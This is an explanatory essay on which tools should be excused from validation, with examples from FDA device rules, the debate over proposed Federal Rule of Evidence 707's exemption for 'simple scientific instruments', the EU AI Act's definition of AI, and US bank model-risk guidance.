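# Where to draw the line between simple tools and systems that need validation

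## What validation is and why some tools are excused from it

Validation means gathering evidence that a tool does what its users need, in the conditions in which they use it. People don't ask for a validation study before reading a thermometer, but many doctors would want one before relying on a summary of a patient's record by a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write more of it. Laws, safety standards and AI testing programmes mostly make a similar distinction. They require evidence for some automated tools and exempt others that seem simple, so somebody has to define which tools are exempt.

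Thermometers were once too unreliable to be excused from validation. In 1881 Leonard Waldo, the astronomer in charge of Yale's Winchester Observatory, warned doctors that many thermometers on sale were wrong by several degrees. In the notice, reprinted as *The Accuracy of Clinical Thermometers*, he blamed makers who guessed at the bore of the tube, and added that a new thermometer could drift by two degrees within a year. Dealers could not detect these errors, so the observatory would test any thermometer for a small fee and certify how far off it was.

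Manufacturers now do that checking. The US Food and Drug Administration's order *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2025) lets a company sell an ordinary electronic thermometer without first notifying the agency and waiting for clearance, provided the company validates the device's specifications and performance through appropriate analysis and testing. The exemption removes the agency's review but not the maker's own validation. Drafters of US evidence law have also proposed an exemption for simple scientific instruments. In all such schemes, a "simple tool" is one that the rule excuses, and each scheme defines the class differently.

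Five tools, some of them far more obviously simple than others, make good test cases for any line:

- A digital thermometer converts the signal from a heat sensor into a temperature on a display.
- A breath-alcohol analyser estimates how much a driver has drunk from a sample of breath, and its reading may end up in court.
- A dose spreadsheet works out how much of a drug to give from figures such as the patient's weight and kidney function.
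- A logistic-regression credit score multiplies facts about a borrower by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default.
- A record summariser is a language model that condenses a patient's notes for a doctor with little time.

### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a tool matches its specification, whether or not the specification suits the use. A thermometer's specification can be a single number, such as the maximum permissible error of 0.1 °C that *Noncontact Body Temperature Measurement* gives for an electronic thermometer. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an AI testing standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that validation requires knowledge of the user, the context and the particular use. A supplier therefore has to learn something about the customer to validate a product, though it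 can verify the product alone.

A dose spreadsheet can meet its specification and still give the wrong dose. For example, a spreadsheet for phenytoin, a drug that stops seizures, might be specified to multiply a child's weight in kilograms by 18 milligrams. A tester enters a hundred weights, gets a hundred correct products and passes the spreadsheet. But the scales on the ward read in pounds, so a nurse who weighs a 20-kilogram child types 44 and gets a dose of 792 milligrams instead of 360. A spreadsheet can also fail verification in a way that makes no difference at the bedside, such as by rounding to whole milligrams when its specification demands two decimal places.

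Published work often fails to distinguish verification from validation. *Anticancer Dose Adjustment for Patients with Renal and Hepatic Dysfunction* describes an Excel tool that recommends doses of cancer drugs for patients whose kidneys or liver work badly. Three clinical pharmacists tried it on 46 invented cases, at least one for each drug, and its answers matched the dosing guideline every time. The paper calls this validation, but most of it was verification, with the guideline as the specification. The pharmacists also rated the tool as easy to use, which is some evidence of validation, but invented cases cannot show how well the tool works with real patients and hurried staff. The terms are no more settled for AI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, was still asking for comments on how to define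 those words.

A deterministic tool is much easier to verify because it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, so a single trial settles each case. The spreadsheet and the credit score are deterministic. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one record can yield two different summaries, and a tester has to run the same case repeatedly and report a rate. A deterministic tool can still give a bad answer every time, as the phenytoin spreadsheet would with its result of 792 milligrams.

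A tool needs more than accuracy to be valid. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of validity that an institution has to show before it relies on a claim about a person. Construct validity means that the tool measures what people take it to measure. Internal validity means that the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied. External validity means that this support carries over to the people and conditions of actual use. The paper gives the example of a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer who reads a forecast of a short stay as a sign of laziness is making a claim that the system's accuracy does not support.

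A credit score can go wrong in the same way if a lender treats a forecast of default as a measure of honesty. It also has an external validity problem, because lenders see repayment only from the applicants they accepted. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, warns hospitals that a medical AI system with a CE mark, the European mark of conformity, may not perform well on their own patients and equipment.

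### What validation costs

A line is needed because validation takes work, and for a record summariser it takes a lot. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a test at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. With two reviewers for each summary, that came to 1,168 readings. The total scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in only 85.3%. That gap would have been hard to find with less work. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of this kind, sets a minimum of two independent experts per review and calls for a statistical justification of the number.

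Validation also takes time, and the tool may change meanwhile. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries. The doctors reported 46 omissions and five statements that were wrong or had no basis in the record. One of the five described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate, although a cardiology note had recorded it as severe. The underlying model dated from March 2023, the doctors tested it in August and September 2024, and the results appeared in January 2026. By then newer models could take in about fifty times as much text.

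The main finding still holds with a newer model, however. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) had one summarise 25 hospital stays, and clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. The automatic detector that found these omissions costs between 3 and 13 cents a summary, which makes routine checking cheap. But building it took the records of 5,000 admissions, and two clinicians still had to confirm that the omissions it flagged mattered.

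Regulation burdens simple devices too. Before the 2025 exemption, the FDA took 231 days to clear one digital thermometer (FDA, 2016). Paperwork adds to the delay. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA expects documented requirements even for software that a manufacturer buys off the shelf, so that test results can be checked against them. The FDA also acknowledges there that "a developer cannot test forever". Small teams may not manage even basic checks. *In-house development and sharing of software* (Walker, 2023), which advises British nuclear medicine departments, notes that software developed by one person in isolation lacks independent review and testing.

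### Two ways to get the line wrong

Any rule for deciding which tools need validation will excuse some that should be validated (wrongful exemption) and require validation of others that do not need it (needless scrutiny).

The damage from an unvalidated spreadsheet can be severe. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* describes the case of Duke University researchers who, in the mid-2000s, reported genetic signatures for predicting which chemotherapy would suit each patient. Clinical trials had begun when two independent statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reconstruct the analysis and found several data-handling errors. One was probably a shift of rows in a spreadsheet, which matched genes with the wrong measurements. The labels for sensitive and resistant patients were also reversed. The university's trials stopped, and journals retracted several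 papers. Whether or not a written rule exempted that spreadsheet from validation, a rule exempting all spreadsheets would exempt others like it.

Needless scrutiny also does harm, because people go on working without the tool. *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin* compared doses that people worked out with and without a calculator. At 18 milligrams per kilogram, 9.3% of the unaided answers were wrong by more than 10%, compared with 0.66% of those worked out with a calculator. At 20 milligrams per kilogram, where the arithmetic is easy, the calculator made no significant difference. Delaying a sound dosing tool would affect many wards. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, 75% of units reported that doctors calculate doses by hand or with a calculator, and only 21% used dedicated software.

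Moving the line to excuse more tools means fewer needless validations but more wrongful exemptions. Suppose a hospital has 100 spreadsheets, ten of which need validation, and nobody knows which ten. It excuses every spreadsheet with fewer than 20 formulas, which exempts 60, including two of the ten. Staff validate the remaining 40, 32 of them needlessly. Management finds this too slow and raises the threshold to 50 formulas. The rule now exempts 80 spreadsheets, including five of the ten. Needless validations fall from 32 to 15, but wrongful exemptions rise from two to five. Only a criterion that sorts spreadsheets better than a count of formulas could reduce both errors. How many needless validations are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful exemption depends on the harm each does.

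The errors also differ in how visible they are. Needless scrutiny raises costs and delays launches, and people complain about it. A wrongly exempted tool produces no test results, so the mistake tends to be discovered only after an accident or by investigators as persistent as Baggerly and Coombes. Rule-makers who listen only to complaints will therefore probably exempt too many tools.

### Gates and tiers

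The line can be a gate, which puts each tool in or out, or a set of tiers, with more evidence required for some tools than for others. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) uses both. It advises medical device manufacturers on the software they use to run their factories and control quality. Its gate generally excludes email and accounting programs from validation. For software that does need validation, the effort rises with the risk, and the burden should be no more than the risk requires. The agency accepts that risk lies on a spectrum but presents it in two classes, depending on whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety.

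Under the guidance, the same program can need different amounts of validation depending on how it is used. A factory that only types time and temperature readings into a commercial spreadsheet may need to do little more than assess the vendor and install the program properly. If the factory adds its own formula to calculate statistics for monitoring the process, it might need to do more validation.

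Some schemes grade tools on a scale and then choose a cutoff. The UK medicines regulator's *Appendix 2* grades clinical calculators in six steps, from general statistical tools to calculators that use hidden tables, and draws the line where users can no longer easily verify the result.

Misclassifying a tool is more serious with a gate than with tiers, because a tool on the wrong side of a gate may get no scrutiny at all, while a tool in the wrong tier still gets some. But tiers require someone to assess every tool to place it. In an office with thousands of small spreadsheets, that assessment could take longer than the validation it was meant to limit.

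### The criteria that rules use

Whatever its form, the line needs a criterion. Eight are in common use.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether the tool fits a word or a name in the rule, such as "simple instrument". |
| Technique | How the tool produces its output, for instance by a fixed formula or by a model that learned from data. |
| Complexity | How many distinct behaviours the tool can show, counted over its inputs and internal states. |
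| Opacity | How far a user is unable to see or check how the tool reached an output. |
| Familiarity | How long and how widely people have used tools of this kind. |
| Failure history | How often the tool, or others like it, went wrong in past use. |
| Consequence | How much harm follows when the tool is wrong and somebody acts on its output. |
| Capability | How wide and how difficult a range of tasks the tool can perform. |

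A tool's technique, complexity, opacity and capability stay the same when a colleague copies it to another hospital. Its familiarity, failure history and potential for harm depend on the setting and what people use it for there. A description of a tool may refer to its technique, as "spreadsheet" does, or to its use, as "accounting software" does.

Walker's advice note describes two spreadsheets that both do arithmetic in cells but are classified differently because of how they are used. One calculates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, which can determine a dose of chemotherapy, and Walker classes it as a medium- or high-risk medical device. The other estimates how much radioactive tracer to draw from a vial. It is not a medical device, because the operator measures the radioactivity before injecting anything. IPEM (2024), the professional body that published the note, generally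 counts software as a device if it controls clinical equipment or influences clinical decisions, but not if it only stores or transfers data.

Actual rules usually mix the two. When the FDA considers an exemption like the one for thermometers, it looks at the device's record of false claims and inherent risks, and at whether the features that make it safe are well established. It also considers whether users would notice a harmful change in time or the change would add little risk, and whether changes would be likely to move the device into another class. On those grounds, it exempted ordinary thermometers but not the patches, probes and swallowed sensors that measure temperature continuously, or the infrared kiosks that screen people at a distance. The devices it did not exempt include newer technology, and the agency's recognised standards may not cover all the testing they need.

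## Writing an exemption for simple instruments in US evidence law

In August 2025 the US federal courts published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The drafters tried to sort tools by describing them, and the rule's last sentence exempted "simple scientific instruments", with thermometers as the main example. So many people objected to the phrase that by May 2026 the drafters were ready to drop it.

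Most of this history comes from the agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers who propose changes to the rules for federal trials. Daniel Capra, a law professor, writes the committee's drafts as its Reporter. The idea for Rule 707 came from Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley. The committee's proposals need approval from a Standing Committee above it, then from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can still block them.

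### Machine output without an expert

Federal judges already screen expert witnesses. Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony:

- will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- applies those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case.

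Lawyers call this the *Daubert* test, after a case in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. The test extends to software that an expert relies on. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case, a damages expert had scored the importance of patents with a third-party tool and could not explain how it calculated the scores. The judge excluded his testimony partly for that reason.

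But Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, and a party can offer a machine's output without one. A police officer might report the match that a facial-recognition program returned, knowing how to run the program but not how it works. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. In a summary reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

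That leaves authentication, which is a much easier standard to meet. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. For a process or system, the party can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) with evidence that it "produces an accurate result". The judge has to decide only that a jury could find the result accurate, even if the judge is not persuaded. A party can also authenticate computer output with a written certificate instead of a witness.

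In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a federal appeals court accepted evidence from an Apple AirTag, a small tracking tag. A woman named Karen, whose mail had not been arriving, tried out the tag by mailing it to her brother, and it reached him. She then mailed it to her own address and tracked it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that she couldn't explain how the device worked, but the court held that her account of using it was enough under Rule 901(b)(9).

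Karen's trial run was a limited form of validation, with one trip and one correct result. It gave some reason to think that the tag could report a location, but did not show how often or by how far it errs, which a judge applying Rule 702 would want to know. Capra thinks the evidence could be admitted only under the lower standard. The AirTag has no GPS receiver, although his memo describes it as a GPS device. It relies on nearby Apple devices to report where they detected it.

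The Justice Department, whose prosecutors often rely on machine output, denied that the gap needs filling. It saw only a handful of anecdotal cases and argued that judges can manage with the existing rules. *United States v. Gogic*, a recent drug-trafficking case in New York, gives that argument some support. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages but could not show how European investigators had produced them. The judge, relying only on the authentication rules, refused to admit the spreadsheets without more proof. Capra replied that depending on those rules is risky because they are not about reliability. The text of the rules does leave a gap, but nobody has measured how much unreliable evidence gets through it.

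Rule 707 would have closed the gap by applying the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would have covered only evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Capra compared the rule to a road sign that says "Go Back". He hoped that parties who faced the same test either way would call an expert.

### From "basic" to "simple"

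The proposal dates from November 2024, according to the National Law Review. An early draft exempted "basic scientific instruments or routinely relied upon commercial software", but the rule the committee published omits the words about software. They would have exempted much of what the rule was meant to cover, possibly including the patent-scoring tool in *Jackson*, because a vendor can claim routine reliance on almost anything that sells well.

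The exemption's wording changed from "basic" to "simple" at the Standing Committee's suggestion. The change made little difference. At least two lawyers who objected to the published rule still called it an exemption for "basic scientific instruments".

Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the drafting committee, said members had worried from the start about wasteful *Daubert* hearings over thermometers. In a note to accompany the rule, the committee described the exempt instruments as ones "relied upon in everyday life" and gave three examples: a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer. The rule referred to simplicity, but the committee explained it in the note as familiarity, which is a different criterion because an AirTag could be familiar without being simple.

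At a meeting in November 2025, Roth asked the committee to delete the exemption. She agreed that nobody should over-regulate thermometers, but she feared that litigants would pass off sophisticated proprietary software as "simple math". A logistic-regression credit score is simple maths, since it only multiplies and adds, but its prediction is still no better than the data used to set its weights.

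Roth suggested that if the committee kept an exemption, it should cover only machines that the general public can use and whose reliability the public knows well. Otherwise the owner of a program might be the only one who knows its limits. The Justice Department thought this wording too broad and too easy to manipulate. One member pointed out that the public may think well of an unreliable tool, and Furman worried that judges would overlook reliability. The committee kept "simple" as a placeholder while it waited for public comments.

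### Why commenters rejected "simple"

More than 70 written comments arrived by February 2026, and 13 people testified at two hearings. Capra counted 59 comments on Rule 707. Three supported it as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it premature. A few civil lawyers said they had never seen anyone offer AI evidence without an expert, but criminal lawyers said it was already happening.

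Hardly anyone defended the exemption. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called it undefined and too narrow. Amy Keller, a lawyer, feared it would admit evidence that the other side should be able to challenge. Both could have been right, because some judges might interpret the vague wording more broadly than others.

The Justice Department criticized the committee's own examples. Two of the three instruments in the note were thermometers, one with mercury and one with a battery. But ovens often contain thermocouples, refrigerators contain thermistors, and some older kitchen appliances use strips of metal. People rely on all of these every day, and some draw their power from the appliance instead of a battery. It was unclear whether the exemption included them or the examples implicitly excluded them. It is hard to imagine a trial that depends on a refrigerator's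 thermistor, but lawyers could make the same argument about any instrument that comes in several designs, because when a rule explains a class by examples, they can use any difference between the examples and the device in court.

The word "scientific" was no clearer. The department argued that a thermometer or a calculator is not a scientific instrument in the way that a laboratory machine for detecting drugs is. On that reading, the exemption would not cover the devices the committee wrote it for. The department also warned against confusing common use with technical simplicity. Courts routinely admit photographs from mobile phones, although the cameras are extremely sophisticated and the witness usually does not know how they work.

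An exemption also implies that the rule would otherwise apply. A nurse can tell a jury that a thermometer read 39 °C because this is a plain observation that needs no expert. Rule 707 therefore never covered such readings. The department argued that by exempting them, the committee was hinting that they might need an expert.

Capra came to much the same view. On pages 161 and 162 of the agenda book, he wrote that the exemption "got no love in the public comment" and had to be removed. He thought it was probably unnecessary anyway, because the output of a simple instrument is either something a judge can accept without proof or not the equivalent of expert testimony.

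If Capra is right, the exemption was also risky, because it could change the outcome only for a tool that a judge called simple even though its output would count as expert testimony. Roth's "simple math" programs are tools of this kind. For a thermometer, the exemption could at most have saved the parties an argument about whether Rule 707 applied, and they could still have argued about the meaning of "simple".

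### Other questions a judge could ask

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recorded that several commenters proposed a different test. The Marsh Law Firm wrote that what matters is "whether the device measures or infers", rather than how simple it is. The New York City Bar Association wanted to limit the rule to "machine-generated inferential evidence" for a similar reason. The rule would then cover the credit score, however simple its arithmetic, but not an electronic scale.

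Most instruments infer something. A digital thermometer infers temperature from an electrical signal, and a breath-alcohol analyser infers blood alcohol from breath. The Justice Department's letter gives a series of cameras in which it isn't obvious where measurement ends and inference begins. The series includes an ordinary mobile phone camera, an infrared home security camera, a camera that records heat, and one that uses AI to steady the picture.

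The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, wanted judges to look at the output instead of the instrument. Judges would ask whether someone is using the machine to produce results that nobody could reasonably doubt, or conclusions that are open to error, uncertainty or bias. An advantage of this test is that the same instrument can be exempt for one use and not for another. A thermometer reading is hard to dispute as evidence that a patient had a fever, but much easier to dispute when software uses a dead body's temperature to estimate the time of death. The weakness is that a judge needs some idea of how reliable the output is before deciding whether to examine its reliability. A judge who has never heard of a program's failures may see no reason to doubt it.

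The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) proposed deleting the exemption and relying on judicial notice, as Roth had earlier. Under Rule 201, a judge can accept a fact without proof if it is generally known or comes from a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". Courts would then not have to define a simple instrument, and a company would struggle to use judicial notice for a secret program.

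In November, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked whether a judge could take judicial notice of the output of DNA software that courts had already admitted in hundreds of cases. Roth thought not, and Shapiro replied that judicial notice must then be narrower than the exemption. Their underlying disagreement was about whether a long record of acceptance in court should excuse a tool from examination. Roth wanted to excuse only instruments whose reliability is beyond reasonable dispute, and a narrow test is better for that purpose.

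Judicial notice has its own difficulty, because a judge who accepts that thermometers work has not established that the one used in the case did. The ACLU's comment also noted that an accurate technology can give a wrong result in a particular case because nobody calibrated the device or updated its software. Leonard Waldo's customers in 1881 knew that thermometers measure temperature, but many of their thermometers were wrong by several degrees.

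### Does "artificial intelligence" draw a better line?

Capra offered the committee three redrafts. All three dropped the exemption for simple instruments, replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", required advance notice to the other side and excluded facts suitable for judicial notice. They differed over experts, with the strictest requiring an expert both to show the judge that the output was reliable and to face cross-examination at trial.

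*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out in full the milder version that members preferred. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether the circumstances of the validation were sufficiently similar to those of the case, and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. The Justice Department had objected to an earlier version of that second factor, which it thought would count against the government's proprietary software.

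The redraft's judicial notice clause has a flaw that the committee could easily fix. The text excludes "facts" that a judge may notice, but the note refers to the reliability of an AI process. A judge might well take notice that digital thermometers are generally reliable, but could hardly do so for the fact that a particular patient's temperature was 39 °C on a particular night.

The definition of AI is a bigger problem. Capra took it from a 2020 Act of Congress, under which AI is a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The five sample tools give some odd results:

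- The credit score predicts default, so it is AI.
- The dose spreadsheet arguably recommends a dose, so it may be AI too.
- Some digital thermometers predict the final temperature from the first few seconds of warming, and a literal reader could include them.
- The record summariser, which nearly everyone would call AI, doesn't obviously predict, recommend or decide anything. The EU's definition avoids this by adding "content" to the list.
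- The breath-alcohol analyser could go either way. A prosecutor would call its result a measurement, and a defence lawyer would call it a prediction.

Roth anticipated the last of these. She warned that people might take "artificial intelligence" to mean only neural networks or machine learning, which would leave out more basic software, such as the programs that calculate blood alcohol. Lawyers have always assumed that an expert who uses those programs must satisfy *Daubert*. She had made a similar point about two DNA programs that do not use machine learning but still produce complex conclusions. But she recognised that coverage would depend on how the rule defined AI rather than on the term itself. Capra said that covering too little might be better than covering too much.

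Under this rule, defining AI too narrowly is a worse mistake than defining it too broadly. The redraft applies only to evidence that is a product of AI *and* would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. An overly broad definition does little harm because an ordinary temperature reading still fails the second condition, but an overly narrow one exempts the tools the committee wrote the rule for, which do meet that condition. For example, if a judge decided that blood-alcohol software is not AI, an officer could offer its result in a federal trial with no more support than Karen gave for her AirTag.

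The published version's term "machine-generated" plainly covered blood-alcohol software, so a prosecutor who wanted to avoid the rule had to argue that the instrument was simple. Under the redraft, a defendant who wants the rule to apply has to argue that the software is AI. The change will likely lead to fewer needless hearings and more wrongful exemptions.

Capra acknowledged that the rule could have begun with the word "evidence" instead of a special term and had exactly the same effect, because its second condition determines which evidence it covers. He changed "machine-generated" mainly because of the politics of rulemaking. Commenters had feared that the term would cover their emails, faxes and trucking logs, and one lawyer worried that it would cover the letter he was writing to the committee. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that even a computer printout is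 literally machine-generated.

Dropping the special term would be the safer choice for anyone who mainly wants to avoid wrongful exemptions. Judges would then have to decide what counts as the equivalent of expert testimony, and that line isn't sharp either. For example, Cellebrite is a program that copies the contents of a phone. According to the Justice Department, every federal appeals court to consider the question has admitted its reports without an expert, yet some supporters of Rule 707 thought the rule would apply to those reports. Still, judges regularly decide where expert testimony begins and have earlier decisions to guide them, whereas they would have had to work out the meaning of "simple scientific instruments" from three examples.

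### Where the proposal stands

In May 2026 the committee agreed that the redraft would need a new round of public comment, but it didn't ask for one. James Dever, the judge who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested having experts in technology and law examine the draft first. In June the Standing Committee sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

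Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gives 15 October as the date for the experts' session. The session was meant to consider whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes were necessary at all, and if so how to word them, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bellin's summary, which Solum posted that same day, says the federal proposal did not survive public comment. The states have not reached consensus either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, with the definition of AI among the sticking points.

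Capra had estimated that a new version could take effect in December 2028 if it went out for comment promptly. Since the committee chose to wait, the earliest date is now probably December 2029. Until then, the rules that let in the AirTag evidence still allow a party in a federal trial to offer a machine's output without an expert.

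## Excluding software by technique or by a list of names

A rule can avoid the word "simple" by exempting tools by technique or by name. The EU's AI Act and the US guidance on bank models both exclude certain techniques, while California and Colorado list products such as calculators and spreadsheets. Both approaches give officials a more definite test than Rule 707 did with "simple scientific instruments". But the same technique can be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and a product's contents can change while its name stays the same.

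### What counts as AI in the EU

The AI Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in its Article 3(1). An AI system runs on a machine, has some degree of autonomy and may adapt after its release. To pursue some objective, it "infers" from its input "how to generate outputs". These may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and they can affect a physical or virtual environment.

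Most of these conditions exclude very little. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret the definition for companies and regulators, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. On the Commission's reading, a program that works out an answer from figures someone typed in has enough autonomy. Adaptiveness is optional, because a system only "may" have it. Inference is therefore the condition that separates AI from other software.

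Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains what inference means. It contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". It says inference can come from machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, or from techniques that work with facts and rules encoded by experts. The Commission's examples of the second kind include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. These are hard to reconcile with the exclusion, since doctors supplied all the medical knowledge in them. Presumably the difference is that an expert system chains its rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, but the Commission does not say how much chaining is enough.

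The Commission applies "infers how" mainly to the period when developers build the system. If a program learned its rules from data, it can be an AI system even if those rules never change. An official therefore can't always classify a tool by inspecting the finished product and may have to find out where its numbers came from.

### Four kinds of software outside the definition

The Commission excludes four groups of systems that, in its view, can infer only narrowly or not at all:

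- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation. One example is a weather simulation that uses machine learning to approximate the physics of clouds and so runs faster. Another predicts network traffic so that a satellite can share out its bandwidth.
- Basic data processing. This group includes a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet program, a sales dashboard and software that tests whether a survey result is statistically significant.
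- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position by a formula, without learning from past games.
- Simple prediction. Examples are forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or a stock price as its historical average.

The examples in the first group use machine learning, which would normally make them AI. The Commission has excluded them because the learned part only speeds up or feeds into an established calculation.

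The chess example shows how little we can tell about a system's capability from its technique. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used broadly the same technique. The example is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, because looking ahead through possible chess moves is a search method, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI.

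The simple prediction group has the strangest boundary, because it depends on performance rather than method. The Commission excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. This is reasonable for a forecast that really is an average, because anyone can understand and check it. But read literally, the wording would also exempt a neural network so poor that an average would do just as well. Its users might believe it was far better than an average until validation showed otherwise.

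### The dispute over logistic regression

A logistic regression, such as the sample credit score, learns from data in the ordinary sense, because a computer finds the weights that best fit past cases. Yet the Commission's first excluded group includes "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples of traditional and well-established optimisation methods.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (February 2025), after the Commission first published them. Its main example was software that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits. The Act treats that use as high-risk and requires testing and risk management. If a logistic regression is not AI, an agency could use one to refuse benefits without meeting those requirements.

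ICCL argued that the guidelines, read as a whole, place regression outside the Act only when it helps with optimisation. The Commission justifies the first group of exclusions by distinguishing adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its "decision making models". A regression that decides who gets benefits involves the second kind of adjustment.

ICCL also found a contradiction with Recital 12, which states that the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission writes that the excluded models have this capacity but still "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". It kept this sentence in the version it issued in July 2025.

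The best defence of the guidelines is that the recital also aims to leave out simpler traditional software. If fitting any line to any data counted as learning, a shopkeeper who added a trend line to a chart of monthly sales would be running an AI system, and the recital's exclusion would cover very little statistical software. The Commission therefore had to treat inference as a matter of degree, as it does when it describes some systems as able to infer "in a narrow manner". The worked examples support a modest reading, since none of them involves a decision about a person. On that reading, the Commission and ICCL agree about benefits, and the problem is a badly drafted paragraph.

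This defence explains why the Commission wanted an exclusion, but the shopkeeper hardly needs one. As the Commission points out, the vast majority of AI systems have no duties under the Act, because most duties depend on a short list of uses. Counting the trend line as AI would not burden the shopkeeper, while leaving out a regression that refuses people benefits could harm them considerably. Since a system must meet the definition before the list of uses matters, it would be safer to make the definition wide and rely on the list to narrow the Act's reach. ICCL has the better argument, though a company that prefers the other reading can cite the Commission's words until a court rules.

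### Long use as a sign of simplicity

The Commission also says it "could be" an indication that a system does only basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". ICCL called this reasoning bizarre and the length of use irrelevant.

A technique's long use makes a tool easier to validate, but it doesn't justify skipping validation. Statisticians have had decades to learn how logistic regression goes wrong, and textbooks explain how to check for it, so a reviewer knows what to look for. But an agency may have built its own regression last month from records full of errors, and knowledge of the method doesn't correct those errors.

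Age is also a poor test for excluding a technique, because every technique eventually becomes old. Banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since the early 1990s, yet the Commission lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI. It therefore doesn't consistently treat age as a sign that software isn't AI.

According to a footnote to the same passage, the Act protects old products as well as old methods. Article 111 contains a grandfathering clause for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. That date has probably moved, since EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

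### Models and calculators in banks

In 2011, long before the AI Act, US regulators issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on how banks should validate and control their models. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. Large banks had to decide which of their thousands of spreadsheets were models and which were only calculators.

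A common way to decide is to ask whether the output is an estimate. Suppose one spreadsheet adds up the balances of 10,000 loans. A second person can check the total to the penny. Another spreadsheet multiplies each balance by the borrower's chance of default and adds up the expected losses. Even if every formula is correct, that total may be far too low if a recession causes more borrowers to default than the spreadsheet assumes. Verification is usually enough for the first spreadsheet, but the second needs validation because it contains an assumption about the world that could be false.

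This is a better reason to draw a line than the age of a method, and it explains why two spreadsheets with equally easy arithmetic can need different treatment. But it still misses some errors, because the phenytoin spreadsheet estimated nothing and yet more than doubled a child's dose when the ward's scales read in pounds.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, a model is a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance to make estimates. The guidance now excludes three things expressly:

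- simple arithmetic, such as the calculations in spreadsheets;
- deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it;
- generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself.

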